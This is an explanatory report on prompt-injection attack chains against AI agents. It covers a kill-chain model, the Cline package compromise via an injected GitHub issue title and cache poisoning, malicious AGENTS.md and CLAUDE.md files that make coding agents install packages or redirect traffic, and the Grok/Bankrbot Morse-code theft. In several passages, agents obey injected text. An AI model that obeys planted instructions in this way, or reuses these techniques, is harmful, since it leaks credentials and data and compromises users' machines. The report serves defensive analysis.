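# Prompt-Injection Attack Chains Against AI Agents in 2026

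## How injected text becomes a chain of actions

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, in which the attacker supplies text that the model treats as an instruction. Large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, produce text by predicting what comes next. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the application's own user and types the text in. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in content that the model reads while working, such as a web page, an email, a bug report or a file, and the application's user is the victim. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve it.

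Prompt injection has greater consequences when the software is an agent, a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools over several steps. A tool is a function that the surrounding program offers to the model, such as searching the web, opening a file, running a command, or sending an email. The model only writes a short request in a fixed format, and ordinary software then carries it out. An attack chain is a series of steps, each of which gives the attacker what the next one needs. Security researchers use "payload" for both the planted text that starts such a chain and any program that the text causes to run.

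Prompt injection became a public concern in September 2022. The programmer Willison named it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases, because both arise from mixing trusted and untrusted text (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). Early attacks were direct and mostly made chatbots ignore their instructions. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), which reviews thirty-six studies and incidents, dates the indirect form to February 2023, when Greshake and colleagues used poisoned web pages to turn Microsoft's Bing Chat against its users. In March 2024 researchers built Morris II, a self-copying email attack, and that October others planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory that made it fetch new orders from the web. *From LLM to agentic AI*, by the security consultant Schneider (2026), describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that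 researchers disclosed in June 2025. A single email could make the assistant send out internal files without a click from anyone. During 2025 researchers also focused increasingly on coding assistants, which can run code and often have access to passwords and keys.

### One sequence of tokens

All these attacks depend on how an agent assembles its input. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) of OpenAI explains how the company's coding agent, Codex, does this, and describes the same loop as the core of every agent. The program first builds a prompt from the system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not normally see), descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request. It then converts this text into tokens, which are integers standing for words or parts of words. The model computes the next token from that sequence, adds it to the end, and repeats this until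 it has produced either an answer for the user or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt, and submits the longer sequence to the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model produces an answer.

If a tool fetches a web page written by a stranger, the page's text enters the same sequence as the system prompt and the user's request. The model computes its next step from the whole sequence.

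Developers label the parts of a model's input. In Codex, each item of the initial prompt has a role, and the roles rank from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user and assistant. But the labels are part of the same sequence as the text they label, and the model gives them weight only because it learned to in training. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, found that role markers have a real effect on models, but that text in a tool's output can imitate them.

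*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives evidence that a model can also lose track of a correct label. The researchers wrapped passages of ordinary web text in the tags of five different roles and trained a classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which tags surrounded each passage. Each passage had the same words in every role, so the classifier could learn only from the tags' effect on that activity. The researchers then put the users' messages from 200 real conversations inside the tags that mark tool output. In all four models, the classifier still rated the messages as user text, with an average probability of 76 to 88 percent, and the probability for tool output never passed 20 percent. If the tags governed how the models internally represented the text, the classifier should have rated the messages as tool output.

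The same measure correlated with the models' behaviour. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in which a web page contained a request to send out a private file, and varied the wording around that request. The attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent does what the injected text asks, was 2 percent for the requests that looked least like user text to the classifier and 70 percent for those that looked most like it. They conclude that models infer who is speaking from how the text sounds, or even from a claim in the text about its source. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the figures apply to the largest commercial systems.

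Researchers have tried to give models the missing boundary between instructions and data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine leading models of the time and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for telling the two apart. Careful prompt wording, automatic prompt optimisation and further training all failed to produce a model that separated them reliably and remained useful. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the model's architecture instead. Ordinary models represent a word the same way whether it belongs to a command or a document, whereas ASIDE rotates the numerical representation of data so that it differs from that of instructions from the start. The altered models separated instructions from data better, even without special safety training.

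Such a design still needs the surrounding program to distinguish instructions from other content, which is difficult when useful work involves following instructions within that content. Willison observes that this ability is what makes language models useful. Coding agents, for instance, take guidance for a folder or project from an instruction file, which is a text file with a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Because the agent is supposed to follow this file, anyone who can edit it can instruct the agent.

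### Why the comparison with SQL injection fails

SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In a SQL injection, a visitor to a website types fragments of SQL into a form field, the site pastes them into its own query, and the database runs them. Prompt injection is similar in that a program also joins trusted and untrusted text and passes the result to something that acts on it.

SQL injection, however, can be prevented with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with gaps in it and supplies the visitor's words separately, as values to fill them. The database treats commands and values as different kinds of thing, so it cannot interpret those words as a command, whatever they contain. Inside a language model, David C points out, there is only ever the "next token". A developer therefore has no way to let the model use an email's contents while ensuring that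 it cannot follow instructions in them. Filters for known bad phrases help little, because an attacker can keep rewording a request.

David C therefore thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be completely fixed, and he prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary one. His pessimism about language models is based on how current models work, so an architecture like ASIDE's could in principle weaken it. However, better separation of instructions and data in tests is much weaker than the guarantee that a parameterised query gives.

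Brodt and colleagues object to the comparison with SQL injection for other reasons. A database gives a predictable result, whereas the same injected text may succeed on one run and fail on the next, so a defence that works in one test may not work in another. They also argue that SQL injection mostly stays inside the database, while a compromised agent can reach anything its permissions allow. This difference in reach is only one of degree, because SQL injection sometimes also lets an attacker run code on the database server.

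### From a planted sentence to the third action

In an invented example, a village baking club gives an agent access to its mailbox and shared folder. The secretary asks for a summary of the week's messages, and the agent opens them. In one, a stranger asks for the date of the summer fair. Below the question, the stranger has added a sentence asking any assistant that reads it for the club's prize-winning shortbread recipe.

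The program appends the message to the prompt, like every other tool output. If the model treats the added sentence as an instruction, it next requests a search of the shared folder for the recipe. This first action returns a file name. The second opens the file, which adds the recipe to the prompt. The third emails the recipe to the stranger. The agent then returns to its task and gives the secretary an accurate summary of the week's messages, which need not mention the recipe.

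Each step depended on the one before, and the stranger never had access to the folder. The club had allowed the agent to search, open and send, so the software did not malfunction in the ordinary sense. The model might also have ignored the injected sentence, and the same message could fail one day and work the next.

The agent could leak the recipe because it had the three capabilities that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data (the shared folder), exposure to untrusted content (the stranger's email), and a way to send data out (outgoing mail). This kind of theft fails if any one is missing. In practice, the way to send data out is the easiest to overlook, since a tool that loads an image from the web or shows the user a link to click can also carry data to an attacker. The trifecta only covers data theft, though. An agent that reads untrusted text and can delete files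 could still be tricked into deleting the club's recipes without sending them to anyone.

### The seven stages of the kill chain

A kill chain is a model that divides an attack into stages, so that defenders can look for a place to interrupt each one. Brodt and colleagues propose seven stages for attacks that begin with a prompt:

1. Initial access: the injected text enters the model's context, meaning the text from which the model works.
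2. Privilege escalation: the attacker gets the model past a restriction that would otherwise stop it, a technique known as jailbreaking.
3. Reconnaissance: the injected text directs the model to find out which files, tools and accounts are within reach.
4. Persistence: the injected text remains in a memory, mailbox or document store and takes effect again in later sessions.
5. Command and control: the agent keeps fetching new instructions from a place that the attacker can update.
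6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, applications, users or devices.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker reaches the goal, for example stolen data, a payment or code running on the victim's machine.

Attackers in a conventional intrusion study the target before they enter, but injected text can direct the model to study the target from inside, after the attack has begun.

Few attacks need every stage. Brodt and colleagues describe both reconnaissance and command and control as optional. An attacker who knows the target application can decide every step in advance, and most goals don't require an ongoing connection to the agent. Persistence is necessary only for command and control. Jailbreaking can also be unnecessary, because initial access may be enough when the injected instruction is for something the model would do anyway. The baking club's agent routinely sends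 files to people, so the shortbread theft consists of only the first and last stages. Lateral movement widens an attack but isn't required to reach the goal. Attackers may also merge stages or run several at once. An agent that can make payments could empty an account in two stages, so the number of stages is a poor guide to an attack's severity.

Prompt injection gets an outsider's instruction into the model's context, while jailbreaking overcomes the model's refusal. People often use the terms as synonyms, and Willison warns that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss the whole subject because they assume the worst outcome is a chatbot embarrassing its maker.

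### Where the harm falls, and how good the evidence is

That assumption was less wrong for early chatbots. Schneider writes that an injection usually spoils one conversation in a chatbot, but in an agent it can change the choice of tools, run them with the user's privileges and feed each result into the next step. Model-layer harm is harm in the model's output, such as a false answer or a leaked conversation. Infrastructure-layer harm affects the systems around the model, including host computers, payment accounts, package registries (the public libraries from which programmers download software) and build pipelines (the automated jobs that test, package and publish software). It also affects credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that prove the right to use a system.

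The boundary between model-layer harm and infrastructure harm is not always sharp. A leaked conversation is model-layer harm, but it becomes infrastructure harm if it contains a working password. The agent's permissions matter more here than the wording of the injected text. David C describes the worst case as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Brodt and colleagues add that if those tools can run code, the injection may be only the first step of a conventional attack, in which the intruder installs ordinary malware and no longer needs the model.

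Reports of prompt injection also differ in how much they prove. In a completed attack, an outsider used injected text to direct an agent on a real system and obtained something. A found attempt is a malicious payload discovered in real use that either was blocked by a defence or has no known victim. In a demonstration, such as Morris II, researchers carry out the attack on their own accounts or test systems.

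A demonstration can establish that a route through a product existed on the day of the test, but not that criminals used it. Willison reports that vendors promptly closed almost all of the routes he had collected, usually by blocking the path by which data could leave. Finding an attempted attack is evidence that somebody was trying, though perhaps not that any agent obeyed. For attacks of this kind, the lack of a known victim is also weak evidence that there were none, since the baking club's secretary, who received an accurate summary, would have had no reason to report anything.

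## The Cline package compromise of February 2026

The best-documented completed attack of 2026 was on Cline, an open-source coding agent available as a code editor extension or as a command-line program, the Cline CLI. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an outsider used one of Cline's credentials to publish an unauthorised version of the CLI, cline@2.3.0, on npm, the main package registry for JavaScript. For about eight hours, anyone who installed that version also received OpenClaw, a separate AI agent they had not asked for. The outsider probably obtained the credential through an injected instruction in the title of a public bug report.

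Most of the evidence comes from three sources. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives Cline's account, published a week after the incident. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes the weakness, which Khan had found in December and reported privately. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reconstructs the attacker's activity from public archives.

### From an issue title to the publishing credentials

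Cline keeps its source code on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Anyone with an account can open an "issue" there, which is usually a bug report. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an automated job that started Anthropic's model Claude whenever someone opened an issue, to analyse the report and write a first reply. The job ran on GitHub Actions, a service that runs build pipelines on temporary computers.

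The maintainers let any GitHub user trigger this job, which copied the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt, so an attacker could use the title to give Claude instructions. The maintainers had also given Claude a tool for running shell commands, so those instructions could lead it to run code. For example, an attacker could write a title telling Claude to install a helper package before continuing with the triage. The package could appear to come from Cline, because GitHub makes changes in somebody's personal copy of a project reachable through the original project's address, as the security company Snyk explains in *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Installing the package automatically ran a script inside it, which Claude had no chance to inspect first.

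Khan tried this on his own copy of Cline's repository, using the same workflow with one small change for logging. Claude Opus 4.5, the model Cline had chosen, followed the injected instructions in every attempt, though he does not say how many he made. Coding agents routinely install packages, so the attack did not need a jailbreak. Rizwan compares the arrangement to giving every GitHub user shell access.

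The attacker could now run code on a temporary computer, but it held little of value. The triage job could read Cline's repository and write to its issues, but could not change the code. The only secret the attacker could reach directly was the key Cline used to access Claude. The credentials for publishing Cline were in another job, which released a test version of the software every night.

The two jobs shared a build cache, a store of files that jobs can reuse instead of downloading them each time. Cline's nightly job used it to store the outside libraries Cline depends on. On GitHub, any job that runs on a repository's main branch can read from and write to this cache, even if its configuration contains nothing about caching. Willison explains in a 2026 post, also titled *Clinejection*, that without the shared cache, the triage job's limited access would have contained much of the damage.

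An attacker in the triage job could replace the nightly job's cached files through a technique called cache poisoning. GitHub does not let a job overwrite a cache entry, and the triage job had no permission to delete one, but GitHub deletes the least recently used entries once a repository's cache exceeds 10 gigabytes. The attacker could therefore fill the cache with junk until the genuine entries were deleted, then save altered files under the same names. At its next run, the nightly job would load those files and run the attacker's code alongside the publishing credentials.

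Cache poisoning had become much easier a month before Cline added the triage job. According to Khan, GitHub removed excess cache entries only once every 24 hours until 20 November 2025. It then began removing them immediately, so an attacker could clear and refill the cache within minutes, during a single run. Khan had published a tool that automated the process. Cline controlled whether its nightly job used the cache. Its normal release job loaded nothing from the cache, and if the nightly job had been built the same way, the attacker's code could not have reached the credentials.

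Cline's nightly jobs held credentials for npm and for the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, two sites that distribute editor extensions. These credentials could also publish normal releases. The extension sites issue credentials to a publisher, and Cline published its nightly and normal extensions under the same identity. npm can restrict a credential to one package, but Cline used one package for both kinds of release. Cline later told Khan that requiring a maintainer's approval for production releases had reduced the exposure. But that rule covered only Cline's own release process, and anyone with the npm credential could upload a package without going through it.

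npm also had a safer way to accept Cline's releases. In trusted publishing, GitHub vouches for the identity of a release job, and npm gives that job a credential that soon expires. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, found from the package records that Cline had set this up but had apparently not turned off publishing with older, long-lived tokens. The outsider therefore needed only one such token to release cline@2.3.0. The release differed from the previous version in its version number and one added instruction, which npm ran automatically on installation and which fetched OpenClaw. The Cline program itself was identical, byte for byte.

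The attacker needed Claude only to get code running in the triage job. The remaining steps were a conventional attack on a build pipeline. Khan and Rizwan both stress that the techniques were already known. The security company Aikido had publicly described the same misconfiguration of AI triage jobs before the attack.

### A private report and a public test

Khan reported the vulnerability on 1 January through GitHub's private reporting system and by email to Cline's security address. He wrote again on 8 January, sent a direct message to Cline's chief executive on 18 January, and sent a final email on 7 February. He received no reply except an automatic ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within half an hour. Rizwan confirms that nobody at Cline had addressed the report until then.

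Khan had tested the attack on a public copy of Cline's repository to avoid interfering with the real one. Bargury found that test issues containing the injected instructions were visible there from 2 January. Khan later said that a different actor found this test and used it directly against Cline, according to an extract from The Register on the news site Briefly, *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*.

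Bargury traced that actor to a GitHub account called "glthub-actions", whose name imitates GitHub's own with a lowercase L in place of the first i. At 3:39 a.m. UTC on 28 January (the evening of 27 January in the eastern United States), the account copied Cline's repository. Twelve minutes later it opened issue 8904 on the real repository, with a title taken from Khan's test. It closed the issue after about five minutes and changed the title to "user error". By the time Bargury looked, the issue and the account were gone from GitHub, and he recovered the record from GH Archive, a public log of GitHub activity. The log also contains further test issues that the account opened and closed up to 31 January.

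He did much of this work with Raptor, a security tool built on Anthropic's coding agent. In his first post, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise*, he writes that Raptor produced a list of suspicious accounts and files in five minutes. He revised the report after Khan explained that two of the accounts belonged to Khan himself. The first post also gives the wrong date, 7 February, for Khan's disclosure. Neither error affects the date of the hostile issue, which comes from the archived record and is earlier than even the incorrect disclosure date.

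### When the attacker obtained the token

Rizwan describes the vulnerability, the possible route through the cache, the failure to cancel the exposed npm token, and the token's use on 17 February, but he does not say when or how the outsider obtained it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method of theft. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* likewise says only that the injection "reportedly" happened.

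Bargury relies on inference here because the archives show that someone put the injected instruction in front of Claude, but not that Claude followed it. He writes that he could not recover the script the helper package was meant to download, although a list at the end of his report marks one copy as recovered. Without the script, there is no public record of what the attacker's code did inside the triage job.

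However, other evidence makes his account convincing. Khan had been checking Cline's build logs since his report and found suspicious failures in the nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February. A clean-up step had failed with no output, which he says is extremely rare in normal use and a known sign of his own cache-poisoning tool malfunctioning. Khan could not tell whether the attacker had entered through the triage job, but he considered it the most obvious route. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed him claiming to hold working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. A week later, someone used an npm token that Cline had failed to revoke.

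This evidence is consistent with a theft before Khan's disclosure. Someone who first learned of the attack from his post would have had about half an hour to use it before Cline removed the triage job, and the same day Cline also stopped its publishing jobs from using the cache. A theft by an unrelated route is still possible, but the nightly failures would then be a coincidence.

Bargury probably dates the theft too early. He says the credentials were compromised when the account opened issue 8904. But in the attack Khan describes, the attacker would have had to wait for a nightly release job to load the poisoned files. That job ran at about 2 a.m. UTC, so the first run after the issue was opened would have been almost a day later, on 29 January. The theft more likely happened between then and the failed runs of early February, or soon after them.

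Bargury also infers that the attacker was a bug hunter, someone who looks for security flaws in the hope of a reward or recognition. Shortly before opening the Cline issue, the same account had tried a different attack on a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. The account had also used a service that security testers commonly use to detect whether a target runs their code, and the altered Cline package that apparently resulted installed a harmless program. But releasing an altered package to unsuspecting users goes well beyond ordinary bug hunting, and the account's name imitates GitHub's, which suggests some wish to avoid notice. The New Relic activity is better evidence of the person's habits than of their purpose in February. There is also no public proof that the person who opened the issue published the package, since a stolen token can be passed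 to someone else. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the culprit and their aims were unknown.

### The token that Cline failed to cancel

Cline might still have prevented the attacker from publishing anything if it had replaced its credentials correctly. After Khan's disclosure on 9 February, Cline began a credential rotation (issuing new credentials and cancelling the old ones). It succeeded with the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, but someone deleted the wrong npm token instead of the exposed one. Cline checked the result on npm's management page for the organisation, which listed no active tokens even though the exposed one still worked.

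Khan then forwarded Cline the anonymous email of 10 February, whose sender claimed that the npm and OpenVSX credentials still worked. On 11 February, Cline replied that it had fully rotated all its publishing credentials, that an audit had found no unauthorised releases, and that users did not need to do anything. The sender was right about the npm token, as Cline acknowledged to Khan on 17 February, after the unauthorised release. The claim about OpenVSX conflicts with Rizwan's account of a successful rotation on 9 February, and no public test shows whether those credentials still worked on 10 February.

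Unanswered reports left the vulnerability open for over five weeks, and the failed token rotation then gave the attacker eight more days. Prompt injection does not explain either delay. If Cline had answered the first email, it could have shut down the triage job more than three weeks before issue 8904. Testing the old npm token directly on 9 February would have revealed the failed rotation.

### About 4,000 downloads

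*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity automatically flagged the unauthorised release, version 2.3.0, 14 minutes after publication. Earlier releases had come from GitHub's automated process with a signed record of their origin, but this one came from an ordinary user account and had no such record. Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. Pacific time. Seven minutes later it marked 2.3.0 as deprecated, which means that npm warns people against using it.

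StepSecurity counted approximately 4,000 downloads of cline@2.3.0 in that time. The number of affected machines is unknown, though some accounts treated the download count as a count of computers, most plainly *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*. The number could be lower, because an automated build system may download the same package on every run and a security scanner may fetch it without installing it. It could also be higher, because a company can download a package once and distribute it to many computers from its own store.

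The figure is also close to Cline's normal traffic. Plate counts 418,545 downloads in the thirty days up to 17 February, or about 4,650 per eight hours on average. So the attack probably reached people and systems that were downloading Cline anyway. Some of them certainly installed the altered version, because Microsoft's threat researchers observed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News.

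### How low was the impact?

Rizwan calls the impact on users low. He points out that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and that the exposure was short and limited to the CLI, and he says nobody accessed user data. Cline also gave a low severity rating to its security advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) reproduces under the heading of an unauthorised publication. Bargury objects to both the heading and the rating, and thinks the severity was as high as it could be. Snyk's analysis of the incident uses the word "low", but its entry for the malicious package is labelled "critical". Snyk also discloses a security partnership with Cline.

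"Low" seems right for the damage that users suffered. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install secretly because it can run commands and read files, and its background service can keep running after a restart. Anyone who controlled that service could reach the passwords and keys on the computer. But Plate found that the altered Cline package did not install or start the service. It left an unused program on the computer, and he thought the attack resembled a prank more than a serious attempt. Likhith also mentions a severe flaw in OpenClaw versions from before 29 January, but it should not have applied because the package fetched the latest version in mid-February. Plate didn't think users needed to replace their passwords and keys, but Snyk advised them to replace any that were accessible on an affected machine.

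The choice of OpenClaw may still have been deliberate. Snyk quotes the security researcher Yuval Zacharia, who argues that an attacker who can send instructions to such an agent would not need custom malware. There is no public evidence that anyone tried to send instructions to the copies installed through Cline.

The attacker had enough access to do much more damage. SafeDep points out that the same automatic instruction could have installed a program that steals credentials on every machine that ran it. The attacker chose a harmless program instead, so the low damage doesn't show how well Cline's defences worked.

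Cline's editor extension was a much larger target than its CLI. It had been installed over five million times, and many editors update extensions automatically. An extension runs with all of its user's permissions and can often read source code and keys. Rizwan states that nobody ever compromised the extension, and Cline's audit supports this for published versions. The company matched every release on the two extension sites between 21 December and 17 February to an authorised build and compared its npm packages with the source code file by file.

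However, an audit of releases cannot show whether someone copied the extension credentials. The extension's nightly job held the credentials for both extension sites, so anyone who could read one could have read the other, and the sender of the anonymous email claimed to have the OpenVSX credential. If the theft happened between 29 January and 3 February, the thief could have published a malicious extension at any time in the six to eleven days before the 9 February rotation. Whether the thief took the VS Code Marketplace credential is unknown. A rating based on the OpenClaw installations omits this exposure, which was the most serious part of the incident.

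### What Cline changed

Cline removed its AI triage jobs entirely. This broke the first link in the attack chain, where the text of a stranger's issue could lead an agent to run code. Rizwan promises that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell access. A planted title could still influence what such an agent reads or how it describes an issue, but it could not make the agent install a package.

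The company also stopped every job that handles publishing credentials from using the GitHub Actions cache. A low-privilege job can therefore no longer affect the nightly release through the cache, which would help even if an attacker got code into that job by a method that didn't involve AI. Cline doesn't control GitHub's rule for clearing a full cache, but attackers can no longer use that rule to reach these credentials.

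Cline now publishes to npm only through trusted publishing and keeps no long-lived npm tokens, so an attacker can no longer steal one and use it later. Rizwan presents signed records of origin as a feature of version 2.4.0 and later, but Likhith and Plate also found them on earlier releases, so the important change seems to be the removal of long-lived tokens. Trusted publishing alone would not stop malicious code that runs inside the release job, because npm would accept that job as genuine, so keeping untrusted files out of the job still matters. Users can check a new version for its signed record, but Plate considers this practical by hand only for packages they install directly, since each may bring in hundreds of others.

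Khan had recommended separate publishing identities and packages for nightly releases, so that a credential stolen from a nightly job could not publish a normal release. Rizwan does not list this among the changes. Removing the long-lived token largely solved the problem on npm, but the extension sites still tied credentials to a publisher. Rizwan says only that Cline is reviewing its other automation credentials and looking for safer alternatives.

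Cline revoked the exposed npm token on 17 February, which ended the attacker's ability to publish. Its staff must now confirm a rotation by testing the old credential, instead of relying on a management page as they did in February. At the time of the post-mortem, Cline was still arranging outside audits of its build pipeline and setting up a formal process for security reports, with response deadlines and active monitoring of the address Khan had written to on 1 January.

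## Other attacks found on real systems

Few completed attacks from 2026 have been confirmed. Apart from Cline, the clearest are a cryptocurrency theft in May and a set of account takeovers reported in June. In both, the attackers wrote openly to a chatbot and did not need to plant anything in a document. Most of the other cases found were attempts. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* summarises the incidents that OWASP, a software-security organisation, collected for the third quarter of 2026, and attributes none of the three leading ones to injected text.

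### Coding agents on developers' machines

The most detailed report of a real attack attempt comes from Forever Security, which monitors AI agents on its customers' computers. The company published the case on 22 October 2026, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026). Forever's software had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing function-color, a malicious npm package. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder.

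The file was about 13 kilobytes long and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), it contained instructions for OpenAI's agent Codex to change its settings for the whole computer, register a tool server chosen by the attacker, and then install the package. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports that Forever's researchers, Weizman and Samet, think the length and dull tone help, because Codex refuses a short request to install a package. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, but it trusts the Downloads folder once the user has worked there.

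Forever blocked the installation, so this is a found attempt. It is stronger evidence than most because an agent on a real computer had already begun to obey. The attack may also have partly succeeded. When the researchers repeated it, Codex changed its settings before installing the package. If the customer's agent did the same, the attacker's server could already have been in its settings when Forever's software blocked the installation. It is unclear from the published accounts whether this happened.

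Weizman and Samet repeated the attack in an isolated virtual machine. They visited a test web page, which saved the file to the Downloads folder as they left, and then started Codex in that folder with a task. Before beginning the task, Codex added the server to its settings and installed the package. It ran the attacker's program in more than 90 percent of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opens a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once. The altered settings applied to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions also loaded the attacker's server, whichever folder the user opened, which Brodt and colleagues would call persistence.

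To see whether the problem went beyond Codex, the researchers built a different attack on Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, using a CLAUDE.md file they wrote themselves. Nobody has found this file on a customer's computer. The file contains an instruction to make a small settings change, supposedly to use a company's internal gateway, but the change sends Claude Code's requests to the researchers' server. Claude Code made the change in about 50 percent of tests. Each request includes the user's login token, and the researchers took over the account by replaying a captured token, without running any code on the victim's machine. The next time Claude Code started in that folder, their server could also pose as the model and send it commands. In about a fifth of tests, the researchers ran code within the same session by getting Claude Code to start a helper agent that connected through their server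 immediately.

The two success rates measure different outcomes, so they are a poor measure of which product is safer, although Weizman and Samet found Claude Code much harder to fool. Help Net Security does not report how many trials either rate is based on.

It is not known who wrote the original file, how it reached the customer's computer, or how many other computers it reached. One possible route is an automatic download from a website. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click or permission, and that the news site BleepingComputer checked a demonstration that did this with a harmless file. Playtech's *Un simplu fișier descărcat de pe internet poate transforma ChatGPT Codex* adds that this depends on the browser and its settings.

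Forever's own data suggest that the conditions for the attack are common. About half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes, and the company counted more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions there. About a quarter of agent sessions open a browser, so an agent could visit the page that saves the file. But these customers bought a product for monitoring agents, so they may use agents more than most people do.

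Weizman and Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is doing its job. That seems too generous, since an agent can take guidance from a file without changing its own settings for the whole computer because the file says so. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change, and the researchers advise users to keep approval prompts on. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* reports finding no public response from either company as of 2 November.

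NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a related demonstration in which a malicious software library wrote the AGENTS.md file. OpenAI concluded that this added little to the existing risk from a compromised library. That argument is reasonable when the attacker can already run code on the machine, but it would not cover a file that arrives from a web page.

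Other researchers have found malicious instruction files in public code repositories. The security company Mitiga spent six months looking for them and published its first results in June 2026, in *AI Agent Supply-Chain Malware in Instruction Files*. Mitiga's fuller report, *PromptLogger*, describes six real cases in which instruction files made a coding agent record prompts, responses, tokens and deployment details and send them to an attacker. These cases are attempted attacks, but any developer who opened one of the repositories with an agent could have lost data. Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026) reports secondhand that the security company JFrog found 42 more repositories seeded with malicious AGENTS.md files in late October.

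Mitiga also found settings files that redirect Claude Code's traffic, much as Forever's test did. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026), a Google post based on files submitted to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, describes two such files, each pointing to a different outside service. These files are not prompt injection by themselves, because the program reads its settings directly and no model has to follow instructions in a text. The services may also simply be resellers of cheap access to Claude. But the files show that the result Forever obtained through injection, a coding agent connecting to somebody else's server, already existed outside the laboratory.

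Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported in June that some software maintainers, annoyed by AI coding assistants, had put hostile instructions into their own projects. The developer of jqwik, a testing tool, made the program's output include an instruction, hidden from human readers, to delete all jqwik tests. It is unclear whether any agent followed the instruction. The attempt was apparently a protest.

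A more damaging attack may not have involved prompt injection. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes an intrusion that the security company Mandiant reported in September. An attacker took over an active coding-assistant session at a software provider, and the assistant recommended a poisoned package from PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. Once installed, the package stole access tokens, repository secrets and source code. The attacker then released a self-copying program that spread across roughly 100 of the company's internal repositories. Trent does not explain how the attacker took over the session, and the attacker could have used a stolen login instead of injected text.

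Two precursors date from 2025. In July, an outsider got a prompt into a published version of Amazon's Q coding extension that told the agent to delete users' files and cloud resources, though Amazon said no customer resources were affected. In August, attackers released malicious versions of Nx, a widely used build tool. The malware prompted AI agents already on the victims' computers to help look for credentials. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) calls this one of the first uses of local agents for credential theft. The attackers' code was already running by then, so the prompt did not give them their initial access.

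### Agents that hold money

The May 2026 theft involved two AI systems on the social network X. Grok is xAI's chatbot, and Bankrbot is an agent that carries out cryptocurrency trades and transfers people request in ordinary language. Bankr, the service behind Bankrbot, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and it had created one for Grok's account.

Bankr's developer, known as 0xDeployer, explained after the theft that whoever controls an X account also controls its wallet. Bankrbot therefore treated a public post from Grok's account as an order from the wallet's owner. But Grok posts replies to strangers, so anyone who could get it to post the right sentence could spend the money in its wallet.

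Grok's wallet had limited permissions until it received a membership token for the "Bankr Club", a digital pass that unlocks transfers. Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* reports that the attacker sent the pass to the wallet as a gift. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте* says only that the attacker discovered the pass there before the attack. If the pass was a gift, the attacker gained the extra privileges through Bankr's own rules, without a jailbreak.

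Next, the attacker asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code and pass the result to Bankrbot. Grok posted the translation, which was a transfer order addressed to Bankrbot, and Bankrbot sent 3 billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB to the attacker's wallet. The attacker sold the DRB and deleted the X account. Kiến Thức's *Grok AI của Elon Musk bị hacker lừa tiền bằng mã Morse* values the DRB at $174,000 to $200,000, depending on the market price.

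The developer confirmed this attack, and the completed transfer is visible on a public blockchain. The attack does not fit neatly into the usual types of injection because the attacker wrote to Grok directly but reached Bankrbot only through Grok's reply. Several accounts give the plausible explanation that Morse code got the order past content filters, but the original message is gone, and there is no public test of whether Grok would have refused the same request in plain English.

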